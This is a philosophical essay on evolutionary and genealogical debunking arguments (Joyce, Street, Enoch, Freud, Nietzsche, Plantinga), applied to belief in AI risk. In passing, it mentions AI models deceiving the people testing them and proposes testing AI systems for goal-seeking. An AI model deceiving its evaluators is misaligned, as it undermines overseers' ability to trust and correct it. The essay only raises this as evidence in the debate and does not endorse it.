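A debunking argument requires that the off-track cause exclude any cause that tracks the truth. Every belief has something off-track somewhere in its explanation, so that alone isn't enough. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this has no bearing on how good his grounds were. Likewise, if the disease only drew Marx's attention to alienation, and he then found independent reason to believe in it, the causal premise is false in the sense the argument needs.

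For the debunking argument to work, the believer must also not have found good reasons later. Perhaps Marx's skin did give him the belief, but he then looked for reasons, found good ones, and kept believing because of them. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. He contrasts it with post hoc rationalisation, in which the off-track influence also determines what the person accepts as a reason. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart, since in both cases the person has a belief and many arguments for it. One rough test is whether the person becomes less confident when an argument fails. Someone who believes because of the arguments should, while a rationaliser will usually find another argument and stay as confident as before.

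A rationaliser's arguments may still be good. Kahane therefore distinguishes whether a person's belief is justified from whether it could be. If Marx was rationalising, his belief in alienation was unjustified, but a reader who works through the same arguments with an open mind may be justified in accepting their conclusion. So a successful debunking argument applies to people whose belief has the bad cause, but not necessarily to everyone who shares that belief.

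This escape is available only while there are reasons to examine. Most people can explain that cruelty is wrong because it causes pain, but if asked why pain is bad, they can only reply that it plainly is. Philosophers call this an intuition, meaning that the claim seems true without argument. Debunking arguments are most powerful here, because a person who loses the intuition has no other support for her belief. Kahane also doubts that she would have any motive to look for more. People normally look for further support because they already have some reason to think a claim is true, and she has just lost hers.

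A further principle can't defend intuitions against a debunking argument if philosophers accept the principle only because it fits those intuitions. Kahane's example is Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules that one could will everyone to follow.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more modest conclusion from evolutionary explanations. People would rather have a great pain behind them than a smaller one still to come, and Parfit thought this preference irrational but easy to explain by evolution. He thought the explanation was neutral about whether the attitude is justified, except that nobody can any longer argue that it must be justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have it either way. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because when only an intuition could support a belief, explaining the intuition away does more than discredit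 the appeal to agreement. Parfit's exception still matters, because an off-track cause that many people share can make their agreement worthless as evidence even if some of them have excellent reasons of their own.

### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that all moral beliefs are open to debunking. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes the thought experiment that made the argument famous. Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. You have gone through life believing that he lost, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce says this discovery puts your belief "on the dubious list", though it doesn't show that the belief is false.

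Joyce thinks evolution has done something similar to everyone. In his account, people evolved the capacity for moral judgement because it made them cooperate, and biologists can explain this without assuming that anything was ever right or wrong. By contrast, people evolved the ability to notice boulders partly because there were boulders around, and those who knew where the boulders were did better. Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for either accepting or rejecting our moral beliefs, though he thinks we might sensibly keep moral talk as a useful fiction.

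Unlike evolution, the pill produces one particular belief. An evolved capacity for moral judgement doesn't settle whether anybody will approve of, say, eating meat. Joyce therefore imagines another pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, with random events in their surroundings determining which ones. He thinks these beliefs would be just as dubious. Sinclair points out that, to debunk particular moral beliefs, debunkers usually assume that the other influences on them are as unconnected with moral truth as evolution is. This is a large assumption, and biology doesn't support it.

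Joyce also relies on a principle that seems too strong. He holds that a belief loses its justification once we can fully explain it without presupposing that it is true. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, reports two counterexamples from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. In the first, a man believes that he will go to work at eight tomorrow. His intentions and expectations fully explain this belief without presupposing that he will get there, since the trains may be on strike, but he is still justified in holding it. In the second, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat is a fluid called caloric. No such fluid exists, so no correct explanation of his belief can presuppose that it is true, but he had good evidence for it.

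If Joyce's principle were right, it would debunk every forecast. The commuter's intention both explains the commuter's belief and makes it likely to be true, as falling air pressure does for the sailor's belief. A debunker therefore has to show that nothing in a belief's explanation has this kind of connection to its truth. Philosophers have proposed several stricter tests of an off-track process, such as whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false, but these tests have counterexamples too.

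### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs the argument at realism about value, the philosophical theory that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, even after careful reflection. She argues that realists can't explain how evolved creatures would come to know such truths. She says her case depends on evolutionary speculations, which she thinks are right in outline.

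Her evidence for the causal premise is the pattern in what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has harmed them deserves to be shunned or punished. Almost nobody thinks they have reason *not* to do something because it would help their family, or that altruists deserve to be punished. If such judgements were common, that would be strong evidence that natural selection had little influence on human values. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to protect their young and to help others that have groomed or fed them.

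Street argues that natural selection shaped simpler inclinations rather than finished moral opinions, and that these inclinations then influenced what people judged on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably have different considered opinions about infanticide.

She then asks realists how this evolutionary influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. They could answer that there is no relation. In that case, relying on evolved values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could reach Bermuda only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs would probably be mistaken. Street regards this conclusion as too sceptical to believe.

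Realists can instead say that evolution tracked moral truths because grasping them benefited our ancestors. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with the rival hypothesis that moral judgements were useful because of the behaviour they led to. People who thought that they should care for their children cared for them, so more of the children survived. This explanation is simpler, because it doesn't mention moral truths. It is also easier to understand, because an animal that fails to notice a fire or a predator may die, whereas moral truths pose no such physical danger. And it can explain inclinations that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who thinks that this tendency is a mistake can't explain it by saying that our ancestors saw the truth.

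Street responds by giving up realism. If what is valuable depends ultimately on what we value, it is no coincidence that our values are roughly right. Joyce uses much the same premises but accepts scepticism about morality, because he thinks moral language does claim to describe independent truths. Kahane points out that this type of argument assumes such truths exist, since a process can only be off-track if there is something for it to track. The argument therefore has no force against a person who never believed in independent moral truths.

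### Enoch's third factor

The epistemic premise is that evolution does not track moral truth. The realist David Enoch offers a way to resist this premise in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). When two things are correlated and neither causes the other, a third may explain both. For example, falling air pressure explains both a storm and a sailor's belief that it is coming.

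Enoch's third factor is that survival is, on the whole, at least somewhat good, perhaps because it makes other goods possible. As Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), summarises the argument, natural selection inclined our ancestors to value survival and the things that promote it. Because survival is good, these evolved beliefs tend to be true, even though moral truths did not cause them. Enoch adds that the agreement between moral belief and moral truth isn't very impressive. Realists admit that people often get morality wrong, so they need only a rough explanation of why moral beliefs tend to be right.

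An obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth. Someone who has taken Joyce's pill could argue in the same way that the pill gives correct results, because it made them believe that Napoleon lost and Napoleon did lose, but this would reassure nobody. Enoch has several answers to the charge that his explanation is too convenient. He doubts that evolution could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction. He also claims to have replaced many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, with a single coincidence. He thinks that mathematical ability depends on the same sort of luck. Finally, he thinks that any remaining unexplained coincidence would make realism somewhat less plausible but wouldn't refute it.

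Sinclair defends a similar use of moral assumptions. In his example, he judges that Jones is wrong to torture someone, partly because it causes unwanted agony. If the agony is what makes it wrong, he is responding to what makes his judgement true, even though an explanation of the judgement need only mention the agony and his evolved moral capacity. Sinclair admits that it is somewhat unsettling to assume at this stage that torture is wrong. He thinks the assumption is legitimate because the debunker has the burden of showing that the evolutionary explanation cuts our judgements off from the truth.

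Sinclair is better placed than the person who took the pill, because that person isn't responding to anything that happened at Waterloo. But to know that he is responding to the *right* thing, Sinclair has to know that agony makes an act wrong, and this is the kind of basic intuition whose origin is in question. Replies of this kind show that a realist can give a consistent account of moral knowledge, but they will do little to reassure someone who has started to wonder whether pain and death only seem bad because of how we evolved.

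### FitzPatrick on reflection

FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, attacks the causal premise. He starts from the fact that people hold many beliefs for reasons. A mathematician, for example, believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers because she has followed Euclid's proof, and a history of the human brain wouldn't explain her belief. To see whether she understood the proof correctly, we have to follow it ourselves.

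FitzPatrick thinks some moral beliefs may be like this. When the Taliban tried to murder Malala Yousafzai for campaigning for girls' education, people all over the world thought it was wicked. A realist can say they thought so because they recognised what made it wicked. Evolution gave them the capacities they used, but they had also trained those capacities through reflection and argument, within traditions of moral inquiry. People have trained their evolved capacities in the same way to do quantum physics and algebraic topology, which would have been no use to hunter-gatherers.

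He argues that evolutionary biology doesn't rule out that people come by their moral beliefs this way, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they do. He also argues that a debunker needs the off-track explanation to be true and complete. He agrees that, to the extent that evolution rather than competent reflection shaped a belief, we shouldn't expect the belief to be reliable.

Street had already considered the idea that reflection could correct evolution's influence on our moral judgements. She replies that people can only assess moral judgements by using other moral judgements. If evolution has contaminated all of them, the ones used to assess the rest are contaminated too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also argues that moral reflection is not independent of evolutionary influence.

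FitzPatrick replies that this makes moral thinking sound like a set of evolved reflexes, when it also draws on a general ability to evaluate things. He says our ancestors needed to be good at this because they had to judge which caves were good to live in and which mushrooms they ought not to eat. The mushroom example supports him less than he suggests. Experience with mushrooms taught our ancestors what to avoid if they wanted to stay alive, but it could not teach them whether staying alive was worth wanting. An ability to choose the right means might have evolved for its accuracy while our basic ends evolved for their effects on reproduction, as Street says.

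Even so, FitzPatrick is right that the burden of proof is on the debunker. An evolutionary story that *could* explain a belief isn't yet a reason to give it up. Kahane, who is more sympathetic to debunking, admits that the usual stories are far from supplying the empirical details. He thinks it may be enough to show that some off-track explanation, no matter which, is much more plausible than the alternative. If moral dispositions arose by random genetic drift rather than natural selection, he says, that would make matters worse, since it would be even more like flipping a coin. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* treats natural selection as essential, because the connection with biology is supposed to make the argument more credible than traditional scepticism. A debunker who says less about the cause is harder to refute but can claim less scientific authority.

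### Where the debunking stops

Some philosophers have tried to use evolution against their opponents' moral beliefs while keeping their own. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that we evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters because such violence has existed for a very long time, and that we have no such reaction to killing by pulling a lever. Peter Singer adds that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Both take this to support utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and to count against the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better results.

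Kahane objects that the epistemic premise covers far more than its proponents intend. If evolution does not track moral truth, the problem applies to every moral belief that evolution shaped. Greene is uncomfortable saying that he may ignore starving children far away when only an accident of evolution makes him insensitive to them. An egoist can object in the same way to sacrificing himself for others, since only an accident of evolution makes him sensitive to them at all.

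Singer answers that evolution explains our concern for relatives and for people who may return a favour, but not an impartial concern for everyone, which he attributes to reason. Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden. Somebody points out that there is nothing special about *his* grass, so if he counts any blades, he should count all the blades in the world. The reasoning is valid, but if counting some of the grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, extending this concern to everybody doesn't justify it. Utilitarians also need to say what well-being is, and the belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by evolution.

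FitzPatrick makes the same complaint about a later version of the argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, and invents a debunking story for their own view. Perhaps our ancestors evolved a fairly indiscriminate sympathy, which was adaptive because nearly everyone they met belonged to their own small group. Concern for all of humanity would then be a misfiring of this sympathy, made more systematic by reasoning. FitzPatrick doesn't believe this story, but he thinks that if merely possible explanations could debunk a belief, impartial utilitarianism would be debunked along with its rivals.

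It may be possible to debunk only some moral beliefs. Moral opinions vary a great deal between cultures, so evolution can't straightforwardly explain all of them, and where its influence is only partial, Kahane thinks people should lower their confidence in proportion. But he expects that serious debunking would remove very many moral beliefs, including some of the most basic, and suspects that what remained would be "more Nietzsche than Singer". He also says that anyone who uses a debunking argument to support their own position must at least first rule out that the same off-track influence, or a similar one, shaped their own belief. This requirement applies well beyond ethics, and people rarely meet it in the middle of an argument.

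### Egeland on the causal story

Egeland thinks that philosophers have wasted effort looking for a single principle that explains why debunking arguments work when they do, and he compares the search to looking for Atlantis. He complains that "failing to track the truth", the phrase that Kahane and others use, isn't informative until someone says what it means. His own version of the argument is about the person's reasons:

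1. S believes that p on the basis of R.
2. R is not a good reason to believe that p, or something else S has reason to believe defeats R, or S hasn't properly based the belief on R.
3. So S's belief that p is unjustified.

A person's reason for a belief may fail to be a good one because it is really wishful thinking, bias or the effect of brain damage. Or the reason may be perfectly good, but the person has since had grounds to distrust it. Egeland thinks that Joyce's argument works in this second way, by giving us evidence that our moral intuitions are unreliable. On some theories of what it means to base a belief on a reason, a person can also fail to base a belief properly on the reason that motivates it, but other theories don't allow this.

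Egeland argues that the form is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Validity establishes little here, because the second premise is already close to the claim that the belief is unjustified. His more useful point is that whether a debunking argument is *sound* depends entirely on the particular causal story the debunker tells. General facts about evolution, religion, or wishful thinking can't replace that story.

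Egeland specifies in a footnote that R must stand for all of S's reasons for believing that p, not only the most embarrassing one. This makes the debunker's task harder. A man may be afraid of flying partly because of a nightmare and partly because he has read the airline's maintenance records. Explaining away the nightmare should reduce his fear only by as much as the nightmare added to it.

### Beliefs with an independent check

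Kahane's two premises and his conditions apply to empirical beliefs as well as moral ones, and so does Egeland's demand for a particular causal story. But a successful argument against an empirical belief usually has much less serious consequences, because the believer can look for independent evidence. Someone who learns that a pill made her believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo can go to a library, read Wellington's dispatch and the memoirs of French officers, and hold the same belief with full justification. If Street is right, someone who loses confidence in his moral beliefs cannot check them this way, since he can only test them against other moral beliefs that have the same history.

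This difference also weakens FitzPatrick's comparison between ethics and physics. Evolution didn't equip anyone to understand electrons, but physicists could train the abilities they had because experiments showed them when they were wrong. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line. Moral traditions have arguments and experience, and perhaps these are enough, but people who disagree about a moral question often disagree about what would count as a mistake. A realist may still be right that moral inquiry leads to the truth, but this is much harder to show to someone who doubts it.

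Third-factor explanations are less suspicious in empirical cases for the same reason. The sailor can check in old logbooks that falling pressure tends to come before storms, without assuming that a storm is coming tonight. Enoch has no similar independent way to check that survival is good.

Empirical beliefs are in one way more vulnerable to debunking than moral beliefs. Street can save moral beliefs from scepticism by holding that moral truth depends on our attitudes, but the facts about a battle or a storm do not depend on them. If the evidence for an empirical belief turns out to be worthless, the believer needs other evidence.

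Evidence is easier to find for some beliefs than for others. The battle of Waterloo left many records of who won, and a forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked tomorrow. Evidence about an unprecedented event decades away is harder to find, and much of what people believe about future AI concerns such events. Where no experiment can yet settle a step in a forecast, thoughtful people may have only their sense of whether it is plausible. They then have no further reasons of the kind Kahane discusses, and an off-track influence on what seems plausible to them would be hardest to correct.

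## Nietzsche and Freud on the origins of religious belief

People tried to explain religion away long before anyone used evolution against morality, and the religion critique resembles their arguments more than Street's or Joyce's. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that a good history of belief in God would make it unnecessary to prove that God doesn't exist. Sigmund Freud thought that people believe in God because they want someone to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche* mentions that scholars often group both men with Karl Marx as practitioners of a "hermeneutics of suspicion", which means looking for hidden motives behind what people say they believe.

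### Nietzsche's clean sweep

In a short section of *Daybreak* (1881) titled "Historical refutation as the definitive refutation", Nietzsche writes that atheists used to try to prove that there is no God. Now, he says, they can show how people could have come to believe in God and why the belief came to matter so much, which makes a proof that God doesn't exist "superfluous". Even when the older atheists had refuted every known proof of God's existence, somebody might always think of a better one. Nietzsche thought that history would solve this problem.

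He was partly right. Suppose people believe in a lake monster, then learn that an innkeeper invented it in 1920 to attract visitors. They can dismiss the monster without searching the lake. But if a fisherman then brings in the carcass of a large unknown animal, they can't dismiss it because the innkeeper made the story up. Similarly, someone who knows the history of belief in God may reasonably stop expecting a better proof, but would still have to consider one if it appeared.

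In this passage, Nietzsche also thinks it is enough to show how the belief *could* have arisen, but FitzPatrick was surely right that a merely possible explanation is no reason to give up a belief. Kahane calls Nietzsche's historical explanations sketchy speculations at best. He also quotes Nietzsche's remark that once people understand where belief in God came from, the belief "falls away". That may be a fair prediction about some people, but people also abandon well-supported beliefs when they learn that those beliefs have embarrassing origins.

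Nietzsche reasoned differently about morality. In a section he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, he complains about historians who expose people's foolish opinions about morality and think they have criticised morality itself. He compares morality to a medicine, which works or fails regardless of whether the patient understands it scientifically or believes an old wives' tale about it. He says that a morality could even have grown out of an error, and that knowing this would have no bearing on its worth, which he wants somebody to test.

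In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, which he published in the same year, Nietzsche claims that ancient nobles called themselves good, meaning strong and proud, and that priests and the people under the nobles' power resented them. Unable to defeat the nobles, these groups called them evil and turned humility into a virtue. Nietzsche told this history to prepare for judging Christian morality by what it does to those who live by it. It can look like the sort of argument he had just rejected, one that condemns the morality because its inventors were spiteful. But he wrote in a note that people who think less of something because of its immoral origin are already relying on a moral judgement.

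The two positions are consistent, because belief in God is a claim about what exists, while a morality is also a way of living, whose effects can be observed. Belief in AI risk is like belief in God in that it is a claim about the world, in this case about what machines are likely to do. The precautions it leads people to recommend are more like the medicine. In *Daybreak*, Nietzsche says that he denies morality as he denies alchemy, by rejecting its premises, but adds that people should still avoid many of the actions they call immoral, for other reasons. Likewise, a government that tests AI models before release to see whether they can help make biological weapons may be doing the right thing, even if the official who suggested the tests was thinking about the Book of Revelation.

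### Freud's illusions

Freud set out his explanation of religion in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). He begins with how helpless people are against earthquakes, floods, disease and death. People can plead with these forces, appease them or bribe them only if there is a will behind them. Freud thinks people know how to do this because they were also helpless as small children, when they had a father whom they feared but who also protected them. When they grow up and find that they are still at the mercy of stronger powers, they imagine those powers as a father.

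One can set out his argument like this:

1. Adults are helpless against nature and death, as they were helpless in childhood, and they wish for a protector like the father they had then.
2. Belief in a God who watches over them satisfies this wish.
3. The evidence for God is too poor to explain why so many people believe so firmly.
4. So people believe in God largely because they wish to.
5. Wishing that something were true has no bearing on whether it is true.
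6. So the fact that people believe in God, however many they are and however sure they feel, is no reason to think that God exists.

In Kahane's terms, the first four steps establish the causal premise and the fifth is the epistemic premise.

Freud spends a chapter on the third step, which is easy to overlook. He remembers learning at school that the town of Konstanz lies on the Bodensee, the lake on Germany's southern border. Anyone who doubts this can go and look, as he did. A school can't send every child round the world to prove that it is a globe, but it can tell them about the evidence, and they could still check for themselves. When Freud asks why he should believe religious doctrines, he gets three answers: that our ancestors believed them, that our ancestors handed down proofs, and that it is forbidden to ask. He finds the last answer the most suspicious, since a society with good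 evidence would be glad to show it.

Freud uses "illusion" in a narrower sense than usual, for a belief that someone holds largely because of a wish. Such a belief need not be false. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because he had no wish for it to be true. Columbus had an illusion when he thought he had found a new sea route to India. A poor girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her also has an illusion, though this has occasionally happened. Freud mentions the alchemists' belief that they could turn other metals into gold as an illusion that might come true, and physicists have since done this in tiny amounts. A delusion, by contrast, conflicts with reality. Freud thinks some religious doctrines are improbable enough to compare with delusions, but that nobody can prove or refute most religious doctrines.

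The Library of Congress' *Future of an Illusion* explains that Freud considered religious ideas "fundamentally disconnected from reality". This is right if it means that the wishes behind these ideas take no account of reality, but it doesn't follow that what people wish for can't exist. Freud says that he isn't assessing whether religious doctrines are true. He only finds it very odd that the universe would be arranged just as we would like, and odder still that our ignorant ancestors would have discovered this.

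### Plantinga's reply

The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga answers Freud in *The F&M Complaint Revisited*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). F and M are Freud and Marx, and Plantinga defends both against the charge that they commit the genetic fallacy. He distinguishes *de facto* objections, that a belief is false, from *de jure* objections, that there is something wrong with holding it, whether or not it is true. Freud's is the *de jure* objection that belief in God lacks warrant, Plantinga's term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Where a belief came from can matter a great deal to whether it has warrant.

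Plantinga thinks Freud has to show that belief in God comes from wish-fulfilment, and doubts that he can. Much of Christianity is unwelcome, including the doctrine that people are sinners who deserve damnation, and plenty of people dislike the idea of somebody who watches everything they do and reads their thoughts. Believers hardly ever say they believe because they want to. A Freudian will reply that the wish is unconscious, and may even treat an indignant denial as confirmation, but then it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

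The only evidence Plantinga can find for Freud's theory is Freud's remark, in his study of Leonardo da Vinci, that young people often lose their faith when their father's authority breaks down. Plantinga points out that this fits the theory badly, because if faith is a defence against a pitiless world, young people should become religious when they discover how pitiless it is, and those with weak fathers should discover it sooner.

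These are good objections to Freud's causal story, but Plantinga's better-known reply grants the story for the sake of argument. Even if people believe in God because they long for him, God may have given them the longing so that they would come to know him. St Augustine thought something like this when he wrote that our hearts are restless until they rest in God. In that case the longing leads people to the truth, as God intended. Freud could rule this out only by assuming that there is no such God, so his complaint about how people come to believe would depend on his atheism. Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, generalises the point, arguing that any plausible objection to the rationality of Christian belief will presuppose an objection to its truth.

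The philosopher Roger White gives a simpler version of this reply. A theist thinks God is ultimately responsible for everything, so she will expect any cause of religious belief that scientists find to trace back to God. When they find one, she has no reason to be surprised and so no reason to change her mind.

Plantinga is unfair to Freud when he says that Freud simply takes it for granted that there is no God. Freud describes the wish for a father first, but he argues that the evidence for religious doctrines is poor before he concludes that they are illusions. Plantinga would answer that belief in God doesn't need evidence of that kind, because if God exists he has probably given people a more direct way of knowing him. This answer is consistent, but it helps only people who already believe. Suppose a woman who is undecided about God wonders whether her neighbours' faith is evidence that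 he exists. Their longing for God may come from him if he exists, but Freud has explained why they would long for him even if he doesn't. Their faith shouldn't change her view unless she thinks such longing is more likely in a world with a God.

Gregory Dawes and Jonathan Jong argue that Plantinga makes Christian belief too easy to defend. As summarized in exapologist (2014), *Dawes and Jong on Defeating Christians*, they hold that a critic can attack the warrant of Christian belief directly, by giving a more plausible account of what causes it and showing that this cause is unreliable. A critic might do this without assuming atheism, by pointing out that the same longing has led people to believe in many gods who can't all exist.

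Pascal's wager is the argument that it is prudent to bet on Christianity. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way, and in *The 'Diderot Objection' to Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology*, Aijaz (2023) says that this applies to Plantinga too. If Aijaz is right, Plantinga's reply shows at most that believers of several faiths can each hold a consistent position.

### Whether a believer in AI risk could reply in this way

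A believer in AI risk can't use Plantinga's reply. According to theism, God made human minds and wants people to know him. So if theism is true, there is some reason to expect that whatever leads people to believe in God tends to lead them to the truth. Belief in AI risk is about what machines will probably do, and it implies nothing about why people come to hold it.

Suppose a man expects AI to destroy humanity only because he longs to live in dramatic times. He would have this longing whether or not AI was dangerous, so his conviction is equally likely in either case and, by Bayes' rule, should not change the odds that AI is dangerous. Even if AI does turn out to be dangerous, that won't show that his longing was a good guide, because he will have been right only by luck.

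A critic can therefore use Freud's argument against belief in AI risk without first assuming that AI is safe, which makes this belief more vulnerable than theism to such arguments. Once the critic has shown that someone believes only because of a wish, the critic has very little left to prove.

The believer in AI risk has to reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a wish explains the belief. A researcher might say that she became worried when she saw models deceive the people testing them. If so, something about AI itself explains her belief, and Freud's argument doesn't apply to her. She can also tell the doubter how to run the test, which Freud would have praised.

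The closest parallel to Plantinga's reply would replace God with natural selection. Perhaps we evolved to fear powerful rivals because people who feared them lived longer, so even an instinctive fear of AI is some evidence of danger. I wouldn't dismiss this argument completely, but it is weak. Selection could adjust our fears only to dangers our ancestors met, and it may well have favoured fears that arise too easily, because a false alarm is much less harmful than failing to run from a lion.

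### Over-active detection of agents

Researchers in the cognitive science of religion explain belief in gods as a result of false alarms. Someone who mistakes the wind in the grass for a leopard loses only a few seconds, but the opposite mistake may be fatal. So our ancestors evolved to suspect an agent, meaning something with intentions, on very slight evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and nearly all of them described the shapes as characters chasing and fighting each other. On this theory, people who sense an agent behind a storm or an illness but can't see one readily accept the idea of an invisible one.

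This is in some ways a better debunking argument than Freud's. It doesn't assume that people believe in God because they wish he existed, so Plantinga's point that much of Christianity is unwelcome doesn't apply to it. We might expect a tendency that evolved for spotting predators to produce frightening gods.

The main reply, which Plantinga and White have already given, is that God could have used this tendency to make people aware of him. The psychologist Justin Barrett, who did much to develop the theory, is a Christian. Another reply seems stronger because it doesn't depend on theism. False alarms usually end when somebody looks. A hiker hears a twig snap, thinks of a bear, turns round and sees a squirrel. The theory may explain why the idea of a god comes easily to people, but an explanation of why they keep believing in one for a lifetime must also include what their parents and priests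 teach them.

Critics of AI-risk belief could easily adapt the theory. People thank chatbots and name their vacuum cleaners, so perhaps they also imagine hostile intentions in a machine that has none. Andreessen comes close to this when he calls the idea that AI might develop a motive a superstitious handwave. But a person who sees a mind in a polite chatbot is at least as likely to trust it as to fear it, so the tendency doesn't particularly favour belief in danger. Researchers can also test an AI system for goals, as nobody can test a storm god, by blocking one route to a goal and seeing whether the system finds another.

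### What wish a belief in doom could serve

Freud's theory that religious belief comes from wishes fits optimists about AI much better than pessimists. People might well wish for a superintelligent machine that cures every disease, ends poverty and looks after everyone forever, much like the father Freud describes, but hardly anyone wishes for a machine that kills them and their children.

Freud thinks that even a frightening belief can comfort people. In his view, they feel less helpless if they attribute death to an evil will than to blind nature, because they can try to influence a will. A critic might suggest that people who feel overwhelmed by technological change find it easier to fear a single scheming machine, and that alignment research is their way of appeasing it. But this comfort depends on being able to bargain with the machine. In the usual argument for AI risk, the machine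 is indifferent to people and may become too powerful for them to influence at all.

So the critic has to name another motive, such as the wish to matter. Someone who works on AI safety and believes the next few years will decide whether humanity survives will see their job as about the most important in history. Kahane includes vanity among his examples of influences that distort belief, and the wish to matter would be a case of it.

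Another possible motive for belief is the wish for order. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche describes a longing for something firm to hold on to, which he finds in religion, science and politics, and even in people who make a creed of believing in nothing. He also suggests that fear drives people to trace strange things back to familiar ones, and that they then feel they know them. Someone bewildered by the future of AI might feel calmer with a definite story about it, even a terrible one.

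The *Genealogy* suggests a third possibility, resentment. A person who hates the technology industry, or the world as it is, may enjoy the thought that it is heading for ruin. This would explain some of the grim satisfaction that Johnson notices.

All of these motives are plausible, which is part of the difficulty. Nietzsche warns in *The Gay Science* that people make the most mistakes when they reason backwards from an ideal to the need behind it. His example is the desire for destruction, which he thinks can come from hatred but also from an excess of energy. Predictions of destruction can also come from different motives. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he said that part of him regretted his life's work. One could argue that he can't have held such a painful belief because he wanted to, or that the belief appealed to him because it made his life's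 work more momentous than ever. If the wish to matter can explain both pride and regret, then neither is evidence of that wish.

The critic therefore needs to find out what believers do when the wish and the evidence conflict. If people believe in AI risk because they want to matter, they should prefer forecasts in which their own efforts could make the difference, and resist evidence that the problem is either hopeless or easy. Their confidence should also fall if they find equally important work in another field. If they believe because of the evidence, they should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, even if this makes their own work less important. None of the four critics who began the dispute tests this. They would also have to consider the wishes that favor disbelief, since nearly everyone would like AI to be safe, and some people have invested a great deal of money in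 AI.

A critic might do better to attribute belief in AI risk to anxiety than to a wish. Anxious people tend to overestimate dangers without gaining anything from it, and Kahane lists pessimism alongside vanity and self-interest as a distorting influence. Researchers could fairly easily test whether people who believe in AI risk are more anxious than others, and whether they also expect the worst about unrelated things. But this argument would apply just as well to fears of flying or of burglars, and the comparison with religion would add nothing to it.

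## When a belief-forming process counts as unreliable, and the special case of forecasts

A critic who traces AI-risk belief to a wish, to anxiety or to an apocalyptic upbringing still needs the epistemic premise that this cause does not track the truth. Egeland complained that nobody can assess such a premise until someone says what tracking the truth is. Philosophers have proposed four standards: sensitivity, safety, an explanatory connection and reliability. They developed these standards mainly for beliefs about the present, such as whether there is a tree outside the window, and none of them is easy to apply to a forecast.

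### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. A woman looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. If it weren't, she would see a dry street and not believe it was raining, so her belief is sensitive. A man who thinks his football team is the best in the country, and would think so wherever it finished in the league, has an insensitive belief.

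This is close to what people mean when they call an opinion a prejudice, but it can't be a requirement for justified belief in general. The philosopher Roger White showed why in a 2010 paper that Egeland quotes. A jury with fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match is surely justified in believing that the defendant is guilty. But we can imagine a far-fetched story in which he is innocent and conspirators planted all the evidence.

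1. If the jurors are justified in believing that he is guilty, they are justified in believing that the conspiracy story is false, since the two can't both be true.
2. If the conspiracy story were true, the jurors would have exactly the same evidence, so they would still believe that it was false.
3. So their belief that the story is false is insensitive.
4. If justification requires sensitivity, they are not justified in believing that the story is false.
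5. So they are not justified in believing that he is guilty.

The same steps work against any belief whose evidence falls short of proof, which is nearly every belief. Robert Nozick rejected the first step when he made sensitivity a condition of knowledge. But if we reject it, the jurors could know that the defendant is guilty without knowing that he isn't the innocent victim of a plot, which is hard to accept.

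Sensitivity may still be a useful clue. Korman, in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, suggests that we care about it because an insensitive belief probably has no explanatory connection to the facts. But he also describes a dispute that should worry anyone who wants to use the test for debunking. Someone sees children setting fire to a cat and judges that they are doing wrong. To test whether her belief is sensitive, we imagine the situation most like the real one in which the children do nothing wrong, and ask whether she would still condemn them. Most of us imagine them racing their bicycles, which she wouldn't have condemned. But a philosopher who thinks that nothing is ever wrong will say that the real situation is already one in which the children do nothing wrong, and she condemned them anyway.

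The test has the same defect when people disagree about AI. To apply it to Geoffrey Hinton, we ask whether he would still think AI is dangerous if it weren't. A person who thinks AI is safe will say yes, because she thinks this has already happened. A person who agrees with Hinton will imagine machines whose goals are easy to control, and will probably say that Hinton would have noticed. Each person's answer depends on what they already believe about AI, so a critic can't use "he would believe it even if it were false" to discredit Hinton's belief without first assuming that it is false.

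### Safety

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. Justification does not require safety either. In Egeland's example, a girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl could easily have formed a false belief, but she is justified in believing what her mother told her.

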